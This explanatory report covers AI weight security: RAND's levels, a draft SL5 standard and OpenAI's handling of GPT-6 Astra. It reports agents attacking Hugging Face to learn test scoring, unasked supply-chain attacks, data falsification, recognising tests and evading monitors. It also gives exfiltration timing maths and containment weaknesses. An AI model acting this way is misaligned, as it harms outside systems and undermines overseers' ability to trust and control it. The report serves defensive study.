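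Bounties don't test the technical routes fully either. Their rules normally require participants who get into a network to stop and report it, so nobody learns whether the next barrier would have stopped them. Participants also start from outside, while an employee may already have an account on a system with access to the weights. The rewards are small compared with the value of the weights. OpenAI's highest advertised bounty, about $172,000, is roughly 1/450 of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

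RAND still recommends bounties, but as a basic measure alongside an accredited outside firm's review and penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in).

### Five levels of attacker and defence

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The experts helped RAND estimate how feasible each attack vector would be for five classes of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic security. RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to stop the corresponding class of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

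| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main tests RAND adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Internal review at least once a year | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Outside review and penetration test; bug bounty | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Continuous penetration tests; elite outside red team | 2 |
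| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Red team with experience of foreign intelligence services; attempts to get weights out from inside | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Active search for unknown flaws | 8 |

Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for states. A company that plans only for criminals may therefore overlook them.

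A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold after an attacker had defeated all the others. Suppose each layer stops 90% of attacks. Two independent layers would let through one attack in 100, and four would let through one in 10,000. But if one administrator account controls every layer, and attackers capture that account in one attack out of 100, adding layers can't bring their success rate below 1%. RAND therefore wants red teams to attack each layer separately and to count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

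The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that claims to have reached SL3 is relying on its own interpretation of the requirements. The European Union's code of practice has a separate list of weight protections.

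### What an outside red team should do

At SL3, RAND recommends giving the outside team substantial funding, the system's design and code, employee credentials, and any other access that would let it test more of the system. Providing credentials is reasonable because an attacker could get the same ones by tricking an employee. Starting with this access also lets the team spend its time on the barriers closest to the weights, which it might never reach if it had to break in first.

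At SL4, testers also work outward from the server that holds the weights, looking for ways to get information out. Software inside the protected area also repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet, which can reveal a route that someone opened by accident after the last manual test.

SpecterOps has continuously simulated attacks on OpenAI's systems for OpenAI since 2025, which resembles the testing RAND recommends. How much this shows about the security of the weights depends on whether the testers targeted them and what access they started with.

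The price of an attack is a poor measure of security against states. In RAND's example, someone estimates that a method of taking over the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has such a method can use it against many targets, so the next attack costs it far less. Cost figures like FAR.AI's are more useful for judging security against attackers who have to start from nothing.

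### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, version 0.1. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. The group has in mind an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

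The draft requires an air-gapped network, one with no connection to outside networks. Inside it, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated areas that each occupy a single site. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and hardware caps the rate at which data can leave. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Anyone moving more data than the cap allows must use encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

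Two authorised people must be present at all times in the rooms that house the network, and operations on the weights need two approvals. Staff undergo background checks, which are stricter for those with more access. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a state's agents, and say that governments may have to help.

These rules suit a company that uses its best model internally, and the draft mainly addresses a developer close to fully automating AI research. A model on an air-gapped network can't answer requests from the public, and RAND said more research was needed before companies could run a public service at SL5.

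Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies its facilities. Companies must test whether data can escape, but they choose how often. The draft also sets no maximum rate for outgoing data, so two companies with very different limits and test schedules could both claim to comply. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

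The contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. The task force says they do not necessarily endorse the whole document. Their inclusion also does not show that their companies have adopted the measures.

### Anthropic's protections of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards, which cover both the model's safeguards and the security of its weights. Anthropic's policy requires it to strengthen protections when a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI followed similar reasoning in August 2026, when it paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company adopted the stricter standard as a precaution because it had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed the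 threshold.

Anthropic's security goal is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its measures are mainly for non-state attackers, so they are not evidence that the weights would be safe from a determined operation by a major state. The closest match for these attackers in RAND's scheme is the class that SL3 should stop, which also includes disgruntled employees. A company claiming this level of protection should therefore say whether it is protected against theft by its own staff, especially those who already work on systems that process the weights.

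In its announcement, Anthropic reports more than 100 security controls. Two people must authorise access to the weights. Binary allowlisting restricts employees' computers to approved programs, which makes it harder for an intruder to run malicious software. Stricter procedures for changing systems make it harder to weaken a control unnoticed. Anthropic describes these as practices that other security-conscious organisations already follow.

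Anthropic describes its limits on outgoing data, called egress bandwidth controls, as more specific to protecting weights than its other security controls. Model weights are very large files, so limiting the transfer speed can delay a theft even after an intruder has reached them. Anthropic called these controls "preliminary" in May 2025.

The number of controls is weak evidence of how well they work together. Attackers need only one unguarded route, and several controls may depend on the same account or software. An outside reviewer would provide more useful evidence by stating which controls they attacked, what access they started with and how far they got.

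When Cathedral Systems broke into Anthropic's business software in 2026, its AI agents did not reach any model weights, according to Anthropic. This is good evidence that the weight protections work if the agents tried hard to reach the weights, but almost no evidence if they stopped once they reached the sales and personnel systems.

### Checking that a control works

A company can document a control, or even switch it on, without knowing whether it would stop a capable attacker. The table lists common controls, with records that show each one exists and tests that could reveal a failure.

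| Control | Evidence that it exists | Test of whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | List of approved storage locations | Plant marked dummy files elsewhere and see whether the search finds them |
| Access reviews | Dated records of each review | Try accounts of people who have left or changed jobs |
| Authorisation by two people | Policy and system settings | Have one employee try to complete an operation alone |
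| Limit on outgoing data | Configuration or installed hardware | Send harmless data out by every available route |
| Alarms | Alert rules and logs | Imitate a theft without warning the people on duty |
| Hardware attestation | Signed report from the chip | Try to run unsigned code or read protected memory |

Passing one of these tests shows that the control stopped that attempt on that day. Confidence that it would stop a capable attacker requires testers with comparable skill and time who are free to combine methods.

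### How long a theft would take

A limit on outgoing data sets a minimum time for stealing the weights over a network:

time = size of the weights / rate at which data can leave

RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models already took up terabytes of storage. If transfers were limited to one megabyte per second, stealing one terabyte (10¹² bytes) would take 10¹² / 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At ten kilobytes per second, it would take 100 million seconds, or about 3.2 years.

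A thief may not need the whole file of model weights. Developers often store each weight with 16 bits, but RAND notes that models still perform fairly well with four, which would cut the file to a quarter of its size. Many models are also divided into specialised parts, and a quarter of the weights might be enough for some dangerous abilities. If both reductions were possible, the thief would need only a sixteenth of the file. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the stored size.

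| Limit on outgoing data | One terabyte | One tenth of a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 116 days |
| 5% of the weights per year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (an example from RAND's SL3) | 285 years | 29 years |

These times apply only if the limit covers every route. If ten data centres each hold a copy and each has its own limit, a thief who takes a different tenth from each needs only a tenth of the time. Someone who walks out with a portable drive avoids the network limit. RAND therefore bans phones, laptops and storage devices near the weights at SL4, and calls for hardware to enforce the limit so that an intruder can't raise it by changing a setting.

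A delay helps only if someone notices the theft and stops it before the thief has enough data. If transfers are limited to one megabyte per second and the thief needs 0.1 terabytes, the security team has 28 hours to do both. Even 3.2 years may be too short against a state, since RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years.

Experts disagreed strongly about whether such bandwidth limits are practical. A user who receives 100 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, uses 400 bytes per second. RAND's example for SL4 allows about 1,600 bytes per second for a one-terabyte model, enough for four such users. A popular chatbot would need a much higher limit, so its developer would have to rely more on checking the data that leaves.

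For public use, one of RAND's options at SL3 is a narrow interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's answer, so users can't request the weights directly. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning and combining results inside the enclave before sending them out. This works only if the necessary output is much smaller than the weights. If it isn't, they say companies will need other controls.

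### Finding copies and closing old permissions

A company has to know where its weights are before it can protect them. Researchers may copy a model to another server for an experiment and forget to delete the copy. To meet RAND's SL2, a company must prevent such copies or search for them regularly, and to meet SL3, it must keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations.

Testers can estimate how many copies of model weights a search misses by planting dummy files. Suppose they hide 20 and the search finds 17, or 85%. If the same search finds 34 forgotten copies of real weights, the likely total is 34 / 0.85 = 40, so the search missed about six. The estimate will be too low if the dummies were easier to find than the real copies.

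People also keep permissions they no longer need after they change projects or leave. If a company reviews access every six months and permissions become unnecessary at random times between reviews, each one stays active for another three months on average, and for up to six. If ten permissions become unnecessary each month, about 30 unneeded permissions will be active on average.

The 3-month average delay assumes that reviews catch every unnecessary permission. If each review misses one in five, the average rises to 3 + 6 × 0.2/0.8 = 4.5 months. RAND advises that at SL3 nobody have permanent access and employees renew their permissions periodically. If every permission lapses after a week unless the employee renews it, the average delay falls to 3.5 days.

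Background checks also go out of date. Under the draft SL5 standard, the most trusted employees get a new check every 13 months. If a problem began at a random time, the next check would come six and a half months later on average, though the company's continuous monitoring might catch the problem sooner.

### Testing for insiders

Requiring two people to approve an operation protects against one dishonest employee and also against an outsider who has taken over one account. The size of the benefit depends on how many people have access. Suppose each employee independently has a 1% chance of helping a thief. (This figure is invented.)

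| People with access | Chance that at least one would help | Chance that at least two would help |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

The rule cuts the risk by about a factor of ten when 20 people have access, but by little more than half when 100 do. Some of RAND's experts said that weights could not be secure unless the company reduced the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's SL3 lets up to 20 people copy the weights and up to 100 run their own code on them with restricted output.

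Real risks are less independent than assumed in these figures. An intruder who controls the company's sign-in system could impersonate two employees as easily as one, though a dishonest employee would still have to find a willing accomplice.

A tester with a genuine employee account could test the rule by trying to approve their own request, use an emergency override, or open the files without going through the approval software. RAND warns about the last two routes. At SL4, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the software that controls access to the weights, so that an intruder with several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

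### Testing alarms

An alarm test should cover the people who respond as well as the software. If an alert arrives within a minute but nobody reads it until Monday, a thief may have the whole weekend to copy the weights. Testers can simulate a theft without warning the staff on duty, then record when the first alert appeared, when someone understood it and when they cut off access.

RAND suggests planting fake weights on a server that no employee has a reason to use. Opening them sets off an alert, so a tester can also open them to check the response. RAND notes that many experts consider such decoys ineffective, and an attacker who recognises one can avoid it.

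Even if the team detects all of 20 simulated thefts, the sample is so small that the 95% upper bound on its chance of missing the next comparable one is about 14%. Staff may also be unusually alert when they know tests are scheduled, and a quiet intruder may behave very differently from the testers.

During the Cathedral attack, Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. This is better evidence than a list of alert rules because it comes from a real attack that Anthropic had not staged. But to know how much its monitoring missed, Anthropic would have to compare its alerts with a full record of what the agents did.

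### Checking the chips

Even when weights are encrypted in storage, a chip usually has to decrypt them to run the model. Hardware attestation lets another computer check the chip before sending it anything secret. When the chip starts, it records measurements of its firmware (its basic software) and signs them with a key that the manufacturer built in. The other computer verifies the signature, compares the measurements with an approved list, and sends the encrypted weights only if the measurements match.

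Attestation shows that a chip with the right key started with approved firmware, but it doesn't rule out flaws in that firmware. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker might extract data by combining permitted operations, even if each is harmless by itself. A spy who alters a chip during manufacture could install a hidden way around all these protections.

The draft SL5 standard would have companies test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. They would check that the main computer can't read a chip's protected memory, that the chip's signed reports are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned code. Sampling is good at finding common faults but poor at finding a targeted attack. If someone had tampered with ten chips out of 100,000, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 3% chance of including any of them, and even then ordinary tests might not reveal the tampering.

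Current hardware also falls short of the draft. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checks depend partly on the main processor, and manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to ask for stronger security features while chips are still being designed, because manufacturers need years to add them.

### Known leaks and undetected thefts

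By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. These leaks became known because copies circulated publicly, but a spy agency that stole weights would have strong reasons to keep its copy secret.

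Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public, so public reports are weak evidence of how often states succeed. If only one theft in ten came to light, hearing of no theft from a particular company would lower the odds that one had happened by just 10%. A developer can search its own logs, but a skilled intruder may have avoided or altered them.

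A rival who can't reach the weights may still steal the knowledge needed to build a similar model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five levels to this knowledge and identifies 44 ways to steal it. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. Companies can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but employees also remember these methods and discuss them in documents and conversations. Limiting the rate of outgoing data does little to protect the methods. At ten kilobytes per second, a terabyte of weights takes more than three years to transfer, but a one-megabyte document explaining how to train a better model takes 100 seconds.

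## GPT-6 Astra and security that rises with assessed risk

RAND's security levels rise with the skill of the attacker a company wants to keep out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead requires stronger safeguards for models that could do more harm. OpenAI must have these safeguards in place before it releases a model and, for models at the top level, also during development. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at that level for cybersecurity.

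### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, OpenAI combines test results with expert judgement to decide whether a model has reached the High or Critical level.

In the cyber definitions, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is a working way to use a flaw. The table paraphrases OpenAI's definitions. The cyber definition of High comes from *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the cyber definition of Critical from *Path to Astra* (2026), and the biological definitions from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

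| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Develops zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or gives real help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened systems without human help, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack from only a general goal |
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human help |
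| When OpenAI needs safeguards | Before release | During development and before release |

A Critical model needs safeguards during development because it could do damage before any customer can use it. OpenAI plans for the danger that a malicious user directs the model to attack someone, and for the danger that the model takes a harmful action nobody authorised. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

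### From the first warning to release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. Astra was not involved, and none of OpenAI's models had a Critical rating at the time.

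According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it planned to release.

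On 7 August, after a few days of new test results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights.

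OpenAI also began to monitor everything Astra did with tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

On 18 August many of these projects were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold. The run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning. Selected organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

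### Evidence for the Critical rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated because Astra might have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two zero-days during it.

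OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on widely used software. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the version of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary account on a hardened operating system and took full control of the system within 12 hours.

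One browser and one operating system are weak evidence for "many" hardened systems. The outside tests were also less clear-cut. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set of real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The gain was largest on the easy challenges, where the success rate rose from 14% to 63%. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a High rating, but it chose the stricter one.

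### Limiting functions as well as access

OpenAI gave the public a version of Astra that refuses most advanced hacking requests, and reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. Its Daybreak Blue programme will then extend some of these functions to vetted defenders. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such exploits to find out which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber tasks.

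Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Outside tests before release

The system card describes work by several outside groups:

| Tester | What it tested | Access | Result for Astra | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
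| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days, two of them with fast access and the model's reasoning visible | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs | 36 of 100 runs |
| SecureBio | Refusal of biology requests | Version with safeguards | Refused 82.9% of harmful requests and answered 95.3% of harmless ones | 66.2% and 99% |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection | 1,810 selected attacks | Failed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
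| Four private firms | Jailbreaks | Test interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | Not given |
| AISI | Staying within the limits of a task | Simulated tools and internet | Attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs | Not given |

The four private firms had better access than an ordinary attacker, so their failure to find a serious jailbreak is encouraging. But OpenAI does not report how many hours they worked or attempts they made. If each firm's campaign counts as one independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next comparable firm succeeds is about 53%. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company says it has since added mitigations.

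The card reports no jailbreak testing of Astra by AISI, which had repeatedly broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. Another round of testing by AISI would have been more informative than four new campaigns by firms whose success rates are unknown.

OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks in this set were designed to defeat earlier models, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI generated half of the test attacks with an attacking model it had kept out of training, to check whether Astra's refusals generalized beyond the attacks it trained on.

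### Two tests that disagree

OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its assigned task, but reached opposite conclusions about whether it was safer than its predecessor.

In OpenAI's test, the models worked on very difficult hacking problems while the surrounding system contained an easier target they had no authorisation to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test without its usual cyber safeguards.

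AISI gave models a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. Nobody had asked either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Pre-release Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

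The system card reports 60 in 499 runs, which is only 12%. The two figures presumably differ because they come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500.

The disagreement may come partly from what each test measures. Completing a supply-chain attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model could score worse in AISI's test even if it were no more inclined to misbehave. OpenAI's test also covers only two planted services. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to say that a result of zero on this test does not establish that Astra would respect limits elsewhere.

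Astra may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In AISI's runs, it often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But AISI points out that in earlier real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting. Apollo did not treat Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence of good behaviour, because Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting.

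### When the test itself does harm

Testers switch safeguards off because a model's refusal to attack a practice target is little evidence of whether it could, and a developer who relied on that refusal might underestimate the danger. Without the safeguards, only the test environment protects people outside the test. In 2026 that protection failed at two developers and a government institute.

| Who ran the tests | Size | What happened | Internet access |
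|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1,200 agents | About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face | Supposedly blocked |
| Anthropic | 141,006 runs | Models reached the systems of three organisations | On because of a misunderstanding |
| AISI | 122 runs | 19 actions outside the agreed limits, in 10 runs | On deliberately |

OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, based on tests it ran afterwards. Anthropic found its incidents when it reviewed its own past tests. It said a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left live internet access on (The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*). The earliest incident dated from April, so at least one went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused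 its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

AISI attributes 17 of its 19 cases to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Within an hour of the first alert, its staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They also stopped all related evaluations. OpenAI explains that AISI had allowed attacks only on a simulated network and had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the cyber classifiers. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given these choices. AISI also had some warning, since it had reported in July that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

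A short rehearsal would not reliably expose such problems. If three incidents in 141,006 runs reflected a constant risk per run, 1,000 trial runs would have a 98% chance of producing no incidents. The risk was probably concentrated in the runs with live internet access, so checking the connection directly would be far more efficient. The automatic probes that RAND recommends for weight servers would work here too. Testers should repeat the check after every change, because Anthropic's problem came from the set-up rather than from an unusually clever model.

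More explicit instructions also help, but they don't reliably prevent attacks. At the rate AISI measured after ruling out internet use, 1,000 runs would still have about a 98% chance of including at least one attack.

Containment also goes out of date as models improve. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges based on the kinds of software the company uses to contain and filter its models' work. Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI says its security also relies on further layers around these programs. Still, the fact that a test environment contained an older model is weak evidence that it will contain the next one.

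A fully simulated internet, like the one AISI used for Astra, removes most of the danger, but it also gives a capable model more chances to notice that its environment isn't real, which makes the results harder to interpret. Testers who need a live connection can restrict it to the few sites that a task requires and have someone watch the run who can end it. OpenAI's targets allow up to an hour for a pause after the monitoring system surfaces suspicious activity, which is a long time when hundreds of agents are working at once.

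Outside testers need the same protections as developers, and they often have smaller budgets. OpenAI promised in August to recommend security controls to its testing partners. AISI published an account of its own security improvements on 1 October and said it had more work to do.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 of the policy, which the company introduced in February 2026, is built around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned improvements. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

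The policy's chemical and biological thresholds resemble OpenAI's. CB-1 covers known weapons and CB-2 covers novel ones. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. A reader could accept every test result in the card and still disagree about how much help a model must provide to reach CB-2.

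OpenAI has the same difficulty. It rated Astra High but not Critical for biology because the model fell short on four tests of biological design and prediction. The closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI set three of the four thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. Astra would have passed one test if the threshold had been slightly lower, although a single pass would not necessarily have changed the rating.

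The two policies differ most in what follows from a dangerous result. OpenAI's framework makes safeguards a condition of developing a Critical model, and in August the company stopped work that lacked them. Under Anthropic's policy, the decision to pause depends partly on what competitors are doing. This keeps a less careful company from taking the lead because a more careful one stopped. But it also makes the policy weakest when the race is close, which is when a company has the most reason to compromise on safety. Anthropic halted some work that summer, so it may still pause without a firm pledge to do so.

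### The case for thresholds

Strict security is expensive, as the cost of OpenAI's monitoring shows, and applying it to every model would waste much of the effort on models that could do little harm. OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. It rated them High for cybersecurity and gave them the safeguards from the GPT-5.6 models rather than the full set it had built for Astra.

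Stronger safeguards also burden honest users. In SecureBio's test, Astra withheld 4.7% of answers to harmless biology questions, up from 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That burden may be justified for a dangerous model but not for a weak one. The European Union's code of practice follows similar reasoning in letting developers phase in security measures as a model's capabilities grow.

A threshold set in advance also makes a worrying result harder to explain away. Without one, OpenAI's staff would have had to debate in August whether Astra was dangerous enough to justify a delay, while the company was preparing to sell it.

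### Who does the grading

The developer runs most of the tests, sets the pass marks and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5, an earlier model, was safe. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem in the model's cyber safeguards and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

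Astra's Critical rating shows that self-grading is not always lenient, since OpenAI delayed its own product and drew attention to the danger. But OpenAI also judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and it published that conclusion on the same day as the rating. A company under commercial pressure could rate a model's danger strictly if it remained free to judge the safeguards generously. Outside testers would therefore be most useful if they could examine the final safeguards with enough time to do it properly. Apollo had three days, which was too short for firm conclusions.

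### Changing the rules

A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy that becomes inconvenient, and critics of Anthropic's new version would say Anthropic did this. OpenAI announced on 18 August, while it was still deciding what to do about Astra, that it would revise its framework too.

Some revisions are needed to close gaps, though. The Hugging Face attack showed that models below the Critical level could do damage during development, when OpenAI's framework required the least protection. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. To help outsiders tell whether a revision fixes a gap or weakens protection, a company could publish the old and new wording together, explain each change and apply any looser rule only to future models.

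The attack also suggests that a model's behaviour is worth measuring as well as its capability. A model that can break into hardened systems but reliably stays within its task may be safer to run than a weaker one that does not. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, a problem with its behaviour rather than a new level of ability.

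Monitoring may become a less dependable backup safeguard for such models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instruct it to.

### Finding out too late

Staff were already using Astra when OpenAI said it might be Critical. For days or weeks, its weights may have had less protection than the framework would have required. Tests can also miss abilities that better prompting or more computing time would reveal, so OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

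More frequent testing shortens the gap. AISI finds that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every few months. If it doubled every four months and a developer tested every three, that length could grow by 68% between tests (a factor of 2^(3/4)). With monthly tests, it would grow by 19%. These figures describe progress across successive models, and capabilities may advance faster or in jumps during a single training run.

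A developer can also tighten security before it is sure a model requires it. OpenAI tightened its controls when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it settled the question, and Anthropic had adopted its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 on the same basis. It would be safer still to put Critical protections in place when a model approaches the threshold, with enough room for the growth the developer expects before the next test. Some models would get expensive protection they turn out not to need, but the developer could reverse that mistake by relaxing the controls, unlike a theft of the model's weights.

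## The European Union's Code of Practice on security testing

OpenAI and Anthropic write their own safety policies and can change them, but in the European Union they must also obey the AI Act. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models, whose abilities could lead to large-scale harm, for example by helping people build weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that these developers must test their models adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack. A code of practice describes in more detail how developers can fulfil these duties.

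### Status and signatories

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to obey the AI Act. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than with other methods. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

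The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, listed as xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so some of the smaller signatories may have no model that it covers. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list.

### Which attackers to plan for

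The security rules are in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Measure 6.1 requires each developer to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state.

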